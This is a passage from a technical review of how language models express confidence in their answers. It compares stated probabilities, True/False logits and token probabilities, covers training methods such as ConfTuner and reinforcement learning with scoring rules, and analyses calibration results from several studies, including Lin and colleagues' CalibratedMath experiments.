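Li and colleagues list other methods, which build labels from the agreement among repeated responses or from a model's own judgement of how confident a response sounds. Agreement gives each question its own label but takes many samples. SaySelf, which Li and colleagues compare with their own method, uses 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions. Agreement can also be high when the answer is wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*,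 first measured how well calibrated pre-trained models were, and then fine-tuned models on predictions with expressions of uncertainty added.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues object that all such training limits the model to the quality of the constructed labels. They are mostly right, but early stopping in Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests the limit isn't strict. A model that has only partly fitted the labels can do better on individual answers than one that has fitted them closely.

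### Using the outcome as the label

A simpler idea is to use the outcome as the target, "100%" if the answer was right and "0%" if it was wrong. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy. No one has to estimate a probability, and each answer gets its own label.

Consider answers that the model cannot tell apart, of which a fraction $a$ are right. Writing $q_{100}$ and $q_0$ for the probabilities of the two targets and $q_k$ for that of any other token, the same cross-entropy gradients as for the indirect logit average out to

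$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial z_{100}} = q_{100} - a, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial z_0} = q_0 - (1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial z_k} = q_k$$

Training therefore moves $q_{100}$ towards $a$, $q_0$ towards $1-a$ and everything else towards zero. The weighted average of the values is then

$$\bar v = a \times 1 + (1-a) \times 0 = a$$

So the average recovers the true probability. But this method is equivalent to the indirect logit, with "100%" in place of "True" and "0%" in place of "False". It uses the same labels and loss, and produces the same probabilities. Although the answers are written as percentages, the information is in the logits.

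The text itself is much less useful. Greedy decoding writes "100%" whenever $a$ is above 0.5 and "0%" whenever it is below, so the reply is the same at 0.51 as at 0.99. At $a = 0.7$, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for the weighted average and 0.30 for the greedy reply. Sampling is worse. The model writes "100%" in 70% of runs and "0%" in the rest, whether or not this particular answer is right, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42.

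To get a model to write "70%", training has to score the stated probability as a number. When Lin, Hilton and Evans announced their 2022 paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader commented that they had expected a loss that averages a scoring rule over the probabilities of the different confidence expressions. Someone who was probably one of the paper's authors, since they used "we" for its choices, replied that training a stated probability on the correct answers was impossible without reinforcement learning. In the paper, Lin and colleagues call reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled than their method, and explain that supervised learning was easier to implement with OpenAI's service.

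### Rewarding the number that the model writes

Reinforcement learning needs no target number. The model writes one, and a program rewards it according to the number and the outcome. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B in this way. The model first answered a trivia question and a program graded the answer. The answer then became a fixed part of the input, so training rewarded only the confidence and had no direct reason to change the answers. The model wrote a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converted to a value $v$ between 0 and 1. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

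$$R(v, y) = y \log v + (1-y)\log(1-v)$$

The formula is the cross-entropy loss of the indirect logit with its sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when $v$ equals the probability $a$ that the answer is right. The number inside the logarithm is now the value that the token stands for, whereas for the indirect logit it was the probability of a token. Writing "10" for an answer that is right 70% of the time therefore sharply lowers the expected reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues limited $v$ to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. At $a = 0.7$, the expected reward before any rescaling is −0.61 for writing 7, −0.69 for 5 and −2.07 for 10.

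They rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1 and gave −3 for a reply in the wrong format. They updated the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes a reply more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower, while limiting the size of each change.

### ConfTuner's loss over all the confidence tokens

The reader on LessWrong had suggested something simpler, and Li and colleagues later used essentially that idea. Their method, ConfTuner, has the model answer a question and continue to the point where the confidence comes next. A program takes the logits of the permitted tokens, such as "0" to "100", and applies the softmax to these alone to get $q_0, \dots, q_N$. Token $i$ stands for the value $i/N$. The loss, which they call the tokenized Brier score, is the squared error of each possible reply, weighted by its probability:

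$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

For an answer with a true probability of 0.7, the squared errors work out as follows.

| Value of the token | Squared error if right | Squared error if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Each number in the last column is 0.7 times the second column plus 0.3 times the third. For any value $v$ it equals $(v - 0.7)^2 + 0.21$, so the best token is the one closest to 0.7. The expected loss of a mixture of tokens is a weighted average of their individual losses and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The minimum is therefore to put all the probability on the single best token. Li and colleagues prove this for every true probability and take it as the definition of a proper scoring rule for stated confidence. (If two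 tokens are equally close, they share the minimum.)

Cross-entropy on "100%" and "0%" led to a different result, with 0.7 on one token and 0.3 on the other. Its weighted average is also 0.7, but its expected tokenized Brier score is 0.42, the same as for sampled replies and twice the minimum. Splitting the loss into two parts shows where the extra 0.21 comes from. With $\bar v$ for the weighted average of the token values,

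$$\sum_i q_i (y - v_i)^2 = (y - \bar v)^2 + \sum_i q_i (v_i - \bar v)^2$$

The first part is the ordinary Brier score of the weighted average. The second is the variance of the replies, which is zero only when the model always gives the same reply. A loss with the first part alone would again train a logit score, since many distributions over the tokens have the same average. The variance term concentrates the probability on one token, so the most likely token matches the average. Li and colleagues can then use greedy decoding when they test the model.

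The 2022 reply was thus too strong, though it is easy to see the reasoning behind it. Writing one token out of many is a jump, and a program can't take a derivative through it. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trying replies and estimating from their rewards how the logits should change. But the average loss over all the possible replies, $\bar\ell$, is a smooth function of the logits. Its gradient for token $k$ with squared error $\ell_k$ is

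$$\frac{\partial \bar\ell}{\partial z_k} = q_k\,(\ell_k - \bar\ell)$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with a below-average error and lowers the probability of the rest. Basic reinforcement learning with the negative squared error as its reward estimates the same gradient from samples, but with only 101 possible replies, a program can compute the gradient exactly. This training requires access to the weights and the freedom to choose the loss, so it can't be done through a fine-tuning service that accepts only example texts.

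Many training steps on the same question and answer would push the confidence to 0% or 100%, because the answer's grade never changes and the best confidence to give is always one of those extremes. The indirect logit has the same problem. The model learns to say 70% only if training averages over many different answers that look equally reliable to it. Li and colleagues found that about 2,000 training questions were enough, with one response to each, and trained Llama for two passes. For Llama, they also added an ordinary text-prediction loss to keep it close to the original model, apparently because it otherwise sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself.

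In practice, the model may not put all its probability on one token. At a true probability of 0.7, writing "71" instead of "70" raises the expected loss by only 0.0001, far less than the loss of 0.09 or 0.49 on a single answer. The gradient also contains the factor $q_k$, so a number that the model almost never writes gains probability very slowly. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem because it can reward only the numbers that the model writes during training. This matters for Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model, which mostly stated 8 or higher before training. Cross-entropy with a label such as "30" has no such factor, so it quickly raises the probability of even a very unlikely token, but someone must be able to supply the label.

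ConfTuner can compute its sum exactly because the model states its confidence as a single token after a fixed phrase. If the model first reasons about its uncertainty, or expresses it in a freely worded sentence, there are far too many possible replies to sum over. Training such replies on outcomes still requires sampling them, as reinforcement learning does.

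## Which score is better when neither has been trained?

Most people who want a confidence score will get one without fine-tuning, by asking a chat model for a number, asking it whether its answer is true, or reading the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on five chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They concluded that the models' stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than their conditional probabilities.

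Tian and colleagues use "conditional probability" to mean the share of the most common answer when a question is asked ten times, with another language model grouping answers that have the same meaning. They used this share because many of the models did not return token probabilities. It is neither an answer logit nor P(True).

With the simplest prompt, each model gave one guess and its probability in the same reply. The stated probability had a lower ECE than the sampled share in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test. For GPT-4 on trivia, the ECE was 0.024 for the stated probability and 0.078 for the share. The evidence on ranking was weaker. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, and the stated probability did better in only 8 of the 15 combinations. That measure also rises when the answers are better,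 and the methods did not all score the same answers.

They tested P(True) on one model only, GPT-3.5. Its ECE figures were as follows.

| Score | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), from sampled replies | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Number stated with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number stated in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |

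The number stated with the answer did better than P(True) on all three tests. But P(True) needs a second prompt, so a closer comparison is with a number requested in a second turn (last row), which did better than P(True) on two tests and worse on one. On all three tests, moving the request for a number from the first turn to the second changed the ECE more than replacing P(True) with a second-turn number.

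This version of P(True) was also coarse, because Tian and colleagues had to estimate it from repeated replies. If every reply is "True", the score is exactly 1, and temperature scaling cannot change it. This seems to have happened often. On the science questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the second-turn number from 0.340 to 0.203 but left that of P(True) at 0.309. The Brier score of P(True) was also 0.309, and the two measures are equal when every score is 1, because both are then the share of wrong answers. Ten replies would almost always all be "True" whether the model's probability of "True" was 0.999 or 0.9999. Log-probabilities would distinguish the two, and a temperature of 2.5 would turn them into 0.94 and 0.98.

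Changing the prompt in other ways made a larger difference than choosing between P(True) and a stated probability. When GPT-3.5 had to give four guesses with a probability for each, the ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people are less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

### What human-feedback training does to the probabilities

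Tian and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama-2-70B before and after its chat training and found that the training generally made its log-probabilities worse calibrated. The likely reason is the objective. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, the first is right in 70% of such cases, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that writes the first answer with probability $q$ has an expected reward of

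$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$. Cross-entropy training on the right answers would have stopped at $q = 0.7$.

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired such a model with a temperature of 2.5, which suggests that the damage can be simple. If training multiplied every difference between logits by 2.5, a probability of 0.70 would become 0.89, and dividing the logits by 2.5 would restore it exactly. They point to a similar pattern in earlier tests of gender bias, where the model trained on human feedback scored much like the original model at a lower temperature. However, they called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

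A comparison of raw ECE can therefore depend on whether anyone has fitted one parameter, the temperature. In Tian and colleagues' results, the stated number was usually still better calibrated after temperature scaling. On trivia, scaling improved the ECE of GPT-4's sampled share only to 0.067, compared with 0.024 for the unscaled stated number. But the shares they rescaled came from ten samples, and these have the same problem at 0 and 1 as their P(True).

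### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, examined the choice of text that comes before an answer when a program reads the answer's token probability. Many comparisons treat this choice as a detail. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets: the three that Tian and colleagues had used and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. This gave 20 combinations of model and question set, with 734 to 1,155 questions each.

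Each model answered with Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt, so the answer and the stated number came from the same reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the number and the grade fixed, and computed the length-normalised answer logit with different text before the answer. They did not test the indirect logit or P(True), so their experiment can't show whether a True/False score beats a stated number.

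They read the score in three main contexts. In the "bare" context, the user's message was the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply began with the answer. The second was the same, except that "Answer:" came at the start of the reply. The third was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. To find out which part of that prompt mattered, they also tried an instruction that asked only for a short guess.

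| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" in the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original prompt for guess and probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The stated number was unchanged, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. It ranks answers better than the token score by 0.134 when the token score is read after the bare question, but the token score is ahead by 0.055 when read after the original prompt. This shift of 0.189 is larger than the average gap of 0.145 in the bare context, and it went in the same direction in all 20 settings. AUROC depends only on order, so the prompt must have changed which answers scored higher than others.

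Most of the gain came from the instruction to give a short guess and nothing else. Adding the request for a probability changed the AUROC by only −0.002 when the reply began with "Guess:". A plausible explanation is that a chat model would normally answer a bare question with a sentence, so the probability of the single word "Paris" depends heavily on how likely the model is to give a one-word answer. When the prompt requires a short answer, more of the remaining variation comes from doubt about the answer. Two other results fit this explanation. With lettered options, where even the simplest prompt asked for only a letter, the AUROC shift averaged 0.043 and which score was better never changed. In base models, which have no chat training, the shift was smaller and had no consistent direction, while larger chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did show the shift.

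An answer scores higher when it is scored after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction and scored both sets. The two sets had almost the same average score after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the answers it had produced scored 0.187 higher than the others. A threshold chosen for a model's own answers will therefore be too strict for answers from other sources.

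Recalibration functions also did not transfer between prompts. Isotonic regression fitted on scores from the original prompt and applied to scores from the bare context gave a Brier score 0.124 worse than a function fitted in the bare context. In the opposite direction, the Brier score was 0.149 worse.

### Why the ECE verdict depends on accuracy

Changing the prompt helped the token score in some settings and hurt it in others. These effects cancelled out in the average ECE, which was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt. In a typical setting, the gap between the two kinds of score moved by 0.287, almost as much as the gap's average size of 0.304. The better score changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% intervals for the gap excluded zero under both prompts.

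Accuracy explains the direction. The bare question put the mean token score below accuracy in 18 settings, and the original prompt put it above accuracy in all 20. As a simplification, suppose that every answer in a setting had the mean score.

| Accuracy | ECE of a constant 0.149 | ECE of a constant 0.732 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.151 | 0.432 |
| 0.7 | 0.551 | 0.032 |

The low score looks well calibrated on hard questions and the high score looks well calibrated on easy ones, although neither distinguishes one answer from another. The actual results followed this pattern. The original prompt gave the better-calibrated token score in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 0.5, and in none of the settings where accuracy was below 0.5.

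The grading rule can also change which score is better, because it changes the measured accuracy. Kim and Kang's default rule accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average, excluding TruthfulQA. In the bare context, the token score was mostly below accuracy and the stated number mostly above it, so lowering accuracy brought the token score closer to it and left the stated number further away. If the token score had always been below accuracy and the stated number always above it, the gap between their errors would have moved by 2 × 0.106 = 0.212 in favour of the token score. It moved by 0.181. After the original prompt, both scores were above accuracy, so both got worse by about the same amount and the gap moved by only 0.005.

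### What changes the stated number?

The stated probability can also be a weak guide to which answer is correct. Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. Correct answers got an average of just 0.056 more than wrong answers that another model had given to the same questions. In 46% of these pairs the two probabilities were equal, and in 22% the wrong answer's was higher. Counting ties as half a win, the correct answer won 55% of the comparisons.

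That is much closer to chance than the AUROC of 0.702, which mostly compares answers to different questions. Much of the stated number's ranking ability may therefore come from the models recognising hard questions, as with P(IK), rather than judging the answer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a pair exists only if another model got the question wrong, and such questions tend to be harder. The models did not ignore the answer altogether, since the stated probability averaged 0.183 when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to an unrelated question.

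The models' confidence also depended on how an answer was worded. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first form on the list. When the first form was used as the correct answer, they gave it slightly less confidence than the wrong answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, it also gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one.

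### P(True) against a stated number

Results that include P(True) are fewer and less carefully controlled. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared it with a prompt that asked for ten guesses and a probability for each. They tested four small open models on trivia, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder factual questions. P(True) had the higher AUROC for five of the six models but the lower ECE for only three. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.817 for P(True) and 0.604 for the stated number. With GPT-4.1, P(True) had a similar AUROC to the stated number (0.644 and 0.632) but a much worse ECE (0.547 and 0.338). The probability of the answer itself ranked answers better than the stated number for all six models and better than P(True) for five, with an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-4.1.

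P(True) does better at ranking in these figures, but asking for ten guesses is an unusual way to get a stated number. Asking this way may have changed the model's first choice of answer as well as its confidence.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested confidence scores for answers that are measurements. Models rated texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, such as politeness, formality and emotion. A rating counted as right if it was within a set distance of the human rating, for example 10 points. The ECE figures below are for four open models that allowed all three kinds of score.

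| Model | Stated number | P(True) | Probability of the rating's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.459 | 0.597 | 0.180 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.540 | 0.357 | 0.228 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.425 | 0.693 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.212 |

P(True) was better calibrated than the stated number only for Ministral, and that case is doubtful because the methods were evidently not scoring the same ratings. Ministral's ratings had a correlation of 0.485 with human ratings when it also stated a confidence, but 0.254 in the runs used for the other two scores.

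The large differences in the table are almost entirely differences in how high each score runs overall. Wang, Deng and Yang fitted Platt scaling to each score on nine of the datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the Brier score from 0.420 to 0.215 for the stated number, from 0.599 to 0.214 for P(True), and from 0.261 to 0.211 for the token probability.

In Wang, Deng and Yang's results, Platt scaling had lower Brier scores than temperature scaling. They still prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the order of the scores, whereas they say Platt scaling squeezes them towards the base rate. But Platt scaling also preserves the order, as long as its slope is positive. After temperature scaling, Qwen's stated number and P(True) had Brier scores of about 0.25, the same as always answering 0.5. One would expect this from a model that is usually wrong and usually confident, since no temperature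 can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. The remaining ECE of 0.17 to 0.20 then implies an accuracy of roughly 0.3, and always answering 0.3 would have a Brier score of 0.21. By this rough calculation, which ignores differences between the datasets, none of the three scores did much better than the base rate.

Filtering answers by stated confidence can make an estimate much less accurate. In a case study, GPT-5-nano rated sentences from Federal Reserve meetings by how strongly they favoured tighter monetary policy. Wang, Deng and Yang then estimated how this stance changed with inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.0855 and the model's ratings gave 0.0477. Keeping only the ratings with a stated confidence above 90 lowered the slope to 0.0261, though it should have brought the slope closer to the human one.

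In other studies, too, which score is better depends on the measure. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability and entropy in machine translation. On F1, which combines precision and recall, the stated scores were significantly better in 5 of 10 settings and never significantly worse as a group. On ECE, a normalised entropy was best for both models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the ECE of stated confidence, which had been between 0.16 and 0.27, to at most 0.032. The AUROC of stated confidence was still close to chance, between 0.53 and 0.60.

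Newer closed models can do much better, at least on easy questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The number stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. The paper also reports a "P(True)", which here is a number the model writes in a second call, not a token probability. Its AUROC was 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Claude. Asking with the answer therefore worked better for DeepSeek and asking afterwards worked better for Claude, but with only nine and eight wrong answers, these differences may well be chance.

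Neither P(True) nor a stated number is better in general. P(True) did better at ranking in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests, but the stated number was more often better calibrated before recalibration in the other two studies. That calibration advantage matters less when graded answers are available, because recalibration can remove much of the difference.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning changes what each score measures. Let $r$ be the reasoning that a model writes before its answer $a$ to a question $x$. The probability that the model ends up giving that answer is an average over everything it might have written:

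$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

A score read from the answer's logits after the reasoning measures only how likely the answer is given that reasoning. It leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model will produce. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 12 in 60% of runs and to 15 in the rest, and the final step copies the result with a probability of 0.99. The score is then 0.99 in every run, although the model answers 12 only about 60% of the time.

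A model can take its reasoning into account when it states a probability afterwards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the stated number this way, as depending on the question, the reasoning and the answer. A number stated before the reasoning can depend only on the question, so *CALIBER* (2026) treats the two as different estimates. P(True) takes the reasoning into account only if the True/False prompt includes it. Comparing a number stated after the reasoning with a P(True) prompt that omits the reasoning would give the first method more information.

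There is little direct evidence on whether reasoning before answering changes which score is better. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step explanations did not consistently improve stated probabilities, but their models had not been trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Kim and Kang excluded it from their literature review because it tests no token-based score, and they switched off reasoning in their own experiments.

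Only one of the four open models in the social-science tests was a reasoning model, a small one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Its P(True) was the worst calibrated of the four, with an ECE of 0.693. A related model with 8 billion parameters did somewhat better in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which read the True/False logits on multiple-choice science questions. Its ECE was 0.320 with one True/False prompt and 0.339 with another, compared with 0.383 for the length-normalised answer probability. The Brier scores were 0.360, 0.370 and 0.427, all worse than the 0.25 from always giving a probability of 0.5. Neither result shows how large reasoning models would perform.

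### What must a comparison hold fixed?

The first requirement is that every score and the grade refer to the same answer, word for word. Kim and Kang show the effect of a mismatch by computing the token score for the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, which raised the average AUROC after the original prompt from 0.757 to 0.783. This improvement is useless in practice because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

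The scores should also be based on the same information. For P(True) and a stated number, that requires two follow-up prompts with the same question, answer and reasoning, one asking for True or False and the other for a percentage. The True/False score should come from log-probabilities rather than a handful of replies. If the model instead states the number with its original answer, the comparison also measures the effect of when the model was asked.

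Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using differently worded prompts. The confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8. A difference of that size between P(True) and a stated number could come from the wording alone, so a comparison needs several prompts for each method.

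Grades need the same care, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence and most penalizes the score that was most confident in it. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand, corrected four grades for DeepSeek and three for Claude, and dropped one disputed question. These changes raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909.

With these things fixed, AUROC shows which score ranks the answers better, and intervals computed from the same questions show whether the difference could be due to chance. A comparison should report ECE and the Brier score before and after recalibration, on the same held-out answers. The figures before recalibration matter to someone who has no graded answers and must use the score as it is. Anyone with a few hundred graded answers should give more weight to the figures after recalibration, provided that they use the same prompt as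 the test.

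## What happened when both were trained on the same arithmetic?

The models in those comparisons had no training in judging their own answers. Training could change which score is better, because it can teach a model both which answers to doubt and which scale to use. Lin and colleagues tested this in 2022 by fine-tuning one version of GPT-3 to state a probability and another to predict "True" or "False" after an answer, which gives a score called the indirect logit. Both versions trained on the same addition and subtraction problems, then scored answers to other kinds of arithmetic. The stated probability did much better on one test set, and the indirect logit did better on the other.

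The model was the largest GPT-3 ("davinci"), a base model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. In one of the paper's examples, it gives 17 as the answer to 6 + 5 + 7. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the exact error rates are of historical interest. The design is still relevant because anyone comparing trained scores has to make the same choices about labels, stopping points and test questions.

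### The questions

Lin and colleagues built a test suite called CalibratedMath, in which a program generates the questions and checks the answers. It has 21 tasks, such as rounding, finding remainders and continuing a sequence. Most tasks have several sub-tasks, which differ in the number of digits or in format ("1000" or "1,000"). GPT-3 did much worse on some sub-tasks than others, so a useful confidence score had to vary with the question.

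| Set | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract (training) | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? |
| Multiply-divide (test) | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? |
| Multi-answer (test) | 6 | 16 | Name any perfect square smaller than 100? |

The training set covers a narrow range of arithmetic, even though it has 109 sub-tasks. In 96 of them, the model adds or subtracts two numbers. The other 13 involve rounding, sequences or sums of three numbers.

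Multiply-divide changes the operations, but each question still has one right answer, and the shift in difficulty is fairly small. Multi-answer differs more from the training set, because its questions have several right answers and involve new concepts, such as prime numbers. GPT-3 also gets far more of them right, since questions like "Name any number smaller than 621?" are hard to get wrong. But Lin and colleagues point out in their slides that easier questions aren't necessarily easier to score. A model that has mostly seen wrong answers in training has to become much more confident on Multi-answer.

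Both methods scored the answers that GPT-3 gave before any fine-tuning, and both trained on the same 100 or so questions and answers from each sub-task. Only the labels differed. The label for the stated number was GPT-3's accuracy on the sub-task, while the label for the indirect logit was True or False for each answer.

### The main results

The paper multiplies its scores by 100, so an MSE of 22.0 is a Brier score of 0.220. MAD is ECE computed with the same number of answers in each bin. Lower is better for both MSE and MAD. The constant baseline gives every answer the single probability that scored best on the training set.

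| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Answer logit, untrained | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On Multi-answer, the stated number was clearly the best on both measures. The indirect logit was barely better than the constant on MSE and worse on MAD. On Multiply-divide, the stated number had the highest MSE of the four, and its MAD was more than 2.5 times that of the indirect logit.

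Lin and colleagues conclude that the stated number generalised well to both test sets. This is generous for Multiply-divide, where the stated number's MSE only matched that of giving every question the same probability, and its MAD was more than twice as high. Their abstract's phrase "moderately calibrated" is a better description.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong post by Lin, Hilton and Evans had expected the opposite pattern. Multiplication problems resemble the training problems more closely than requests for prime numbers do, and a model could partly judge their difficulty by counting digits. But GPT-3's accuracy also differs greatly between the two test sets, and this difference matters a great deal.

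The answer logit had the lowest MSE on Multiply-divide, even though it needed no training. Each of those questions has one short correct answer, so the model doesn't have to divide its probability among several, as it does on Multi-answer. Someone who tested only on Multiply-divide might have concluded that neither kind of training was worthwhile.

### What the constant baseline reveals

The paper gives GPT-3's median accuracy for two of the three sets but not its overall accuracy on any of them. The overall figures follow from the constant baseline with a little algebra. On the training set, the constant $c$ with the lowest MSE is simply the overall accuracy. On a test set with accuracy $a$, its MSE is

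$$\text{MSE} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

All the answers have the same score $c$, so the MAD is the distance between $c$ and the accuracy $a$. Subtracting the square of the MAD from the MSE leaves $a(1-a)$, which we can solve for $a$.

For Multiply-divide, this is 0.153 − 0.085² = 0.146, so $a$ is either 0.18 or 0.82. GPT-3 did worse there than on the training set, so 0.18 is correct, and the training accuracy is 0.177 + 0.085 = 0.262. For Multi-answer, 0.341 − 0.311² = 0.244, so $a$ is either 0.58 or 0.42. An accuracy of 0.42 would give a training accuracy of only 0.11, while 0.576 gives 0.265, which agrees with the first result.

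GPT-3 was therefore right on about 26% of the training questions, 58% of Multi-answer and 18% of Multiply-divide. (The medians of 21% for the training set and 65% for Multi-answer differ from these averages because accuracy varied so much between question types.)

Giving a test set's overall accuracy as the probability for every answer would produce an MSE of 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. On Multiply-divide, the indirect logit beats this baseline with an MSE of 11.7, so it carried information about which answers were right, while the stated number falls short of it at 15.5. On Multi-answer, the stated number is the only one of the four methods that beats the baseline. The other three also fail to beat 25.0, the MSE from answering 50% every time.

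### Was the indirect logit uninformative or just too low?

An MSE of 33.7 on Multi-answer could mean that the indirect logit did not separate right answers from wrong ones, or that it separated them but gave probabilities that were far too low. The published figures can partly show which happened.

Perfect recalibration would replace each score with the actual share of right answers at that score, which would lower the MSE by the average squared gap between the two. That average is never smaller than the square of the average gap, which the MAD measures. For example, gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 average 0.3, whose square is 0.09, while their squares average 0.10. Subtracting the square of the MAD from the MSE therefore gives an upper limit on the error that would remain. The limit is approximate because the paper estimates the MAD from a finite number of answers. The figures below are again multiplied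 by 100.

| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Limit after recalibration | Multiply-divide MSE | Limit after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Answer logit, untrained | 37.4 | 26.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Known test accuracy | 24.4 | 24.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

The indirect logit's upper limit on Multi-answer is 19.0, well below the 24.4 from knowing the test accuracy, so it did separate right answers from wrong ones. At least 14.7 points of its 33.7 were calibration error. The stated number's upper limit is almost the same, at 19.3. Either true value could be lower, so the two may not have ranked answers equally well. But the published results don't show that the stated number contained more information about Multi-answer than the indirect logit did, and the stated number's advantage of 11.7 points could come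 entirely from scale.

The answer logit's upper limit, by contrast, is 26.0, which is above 24.4, so the figures don't show that it separated right answers from wrong ones on Multi-answer. It may still have done so, because the true value could be far below the limit.

A rough estimate of the average scores also suggests that scale was a problem. The paper's calibration curves show that both logit scores were much too low on Multi-answer, where 58% of the answers were right. If the indirect logit was too low in every bin, its average was the accuracy minus the calibration error, or 0.576 − 0.384 = 0.19. That is below even the training accuracy of 0.26.

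Lin and colleagues report that the stated number was also too low on Multi-answer, where its average was about 0.41 by the same calculation. On Multiply-divide, its MAD of 0.190 most likely means it was too high, with an average of up to 0.177 + 0.190 = 0.37. Its average may therefore have differed very little between Multiply-divide, where GPT-3 was usually wrong, and Multi-answer, where it was usually right. A score that is high on all questions looks good on easy ones and bad on hard ones, as the token scores did in Kim and Kang's experiments.

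That can't be the whole explanation, because a constant of 0.41 would have an MSE of 27.2 on Multi-answer, and the stated number's MSE was 5 points lower. But the same cause could explain part of the stated number's success there and much of its failure on Multiply-divide.

### Words instead of numbers

Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3 to use their five-word scale, with the same questions, answers and type of label they had used for numbers. If the main result reflected a general difference between stated probabilities and logits, words and numbers should have performed about equally well.

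| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated word | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
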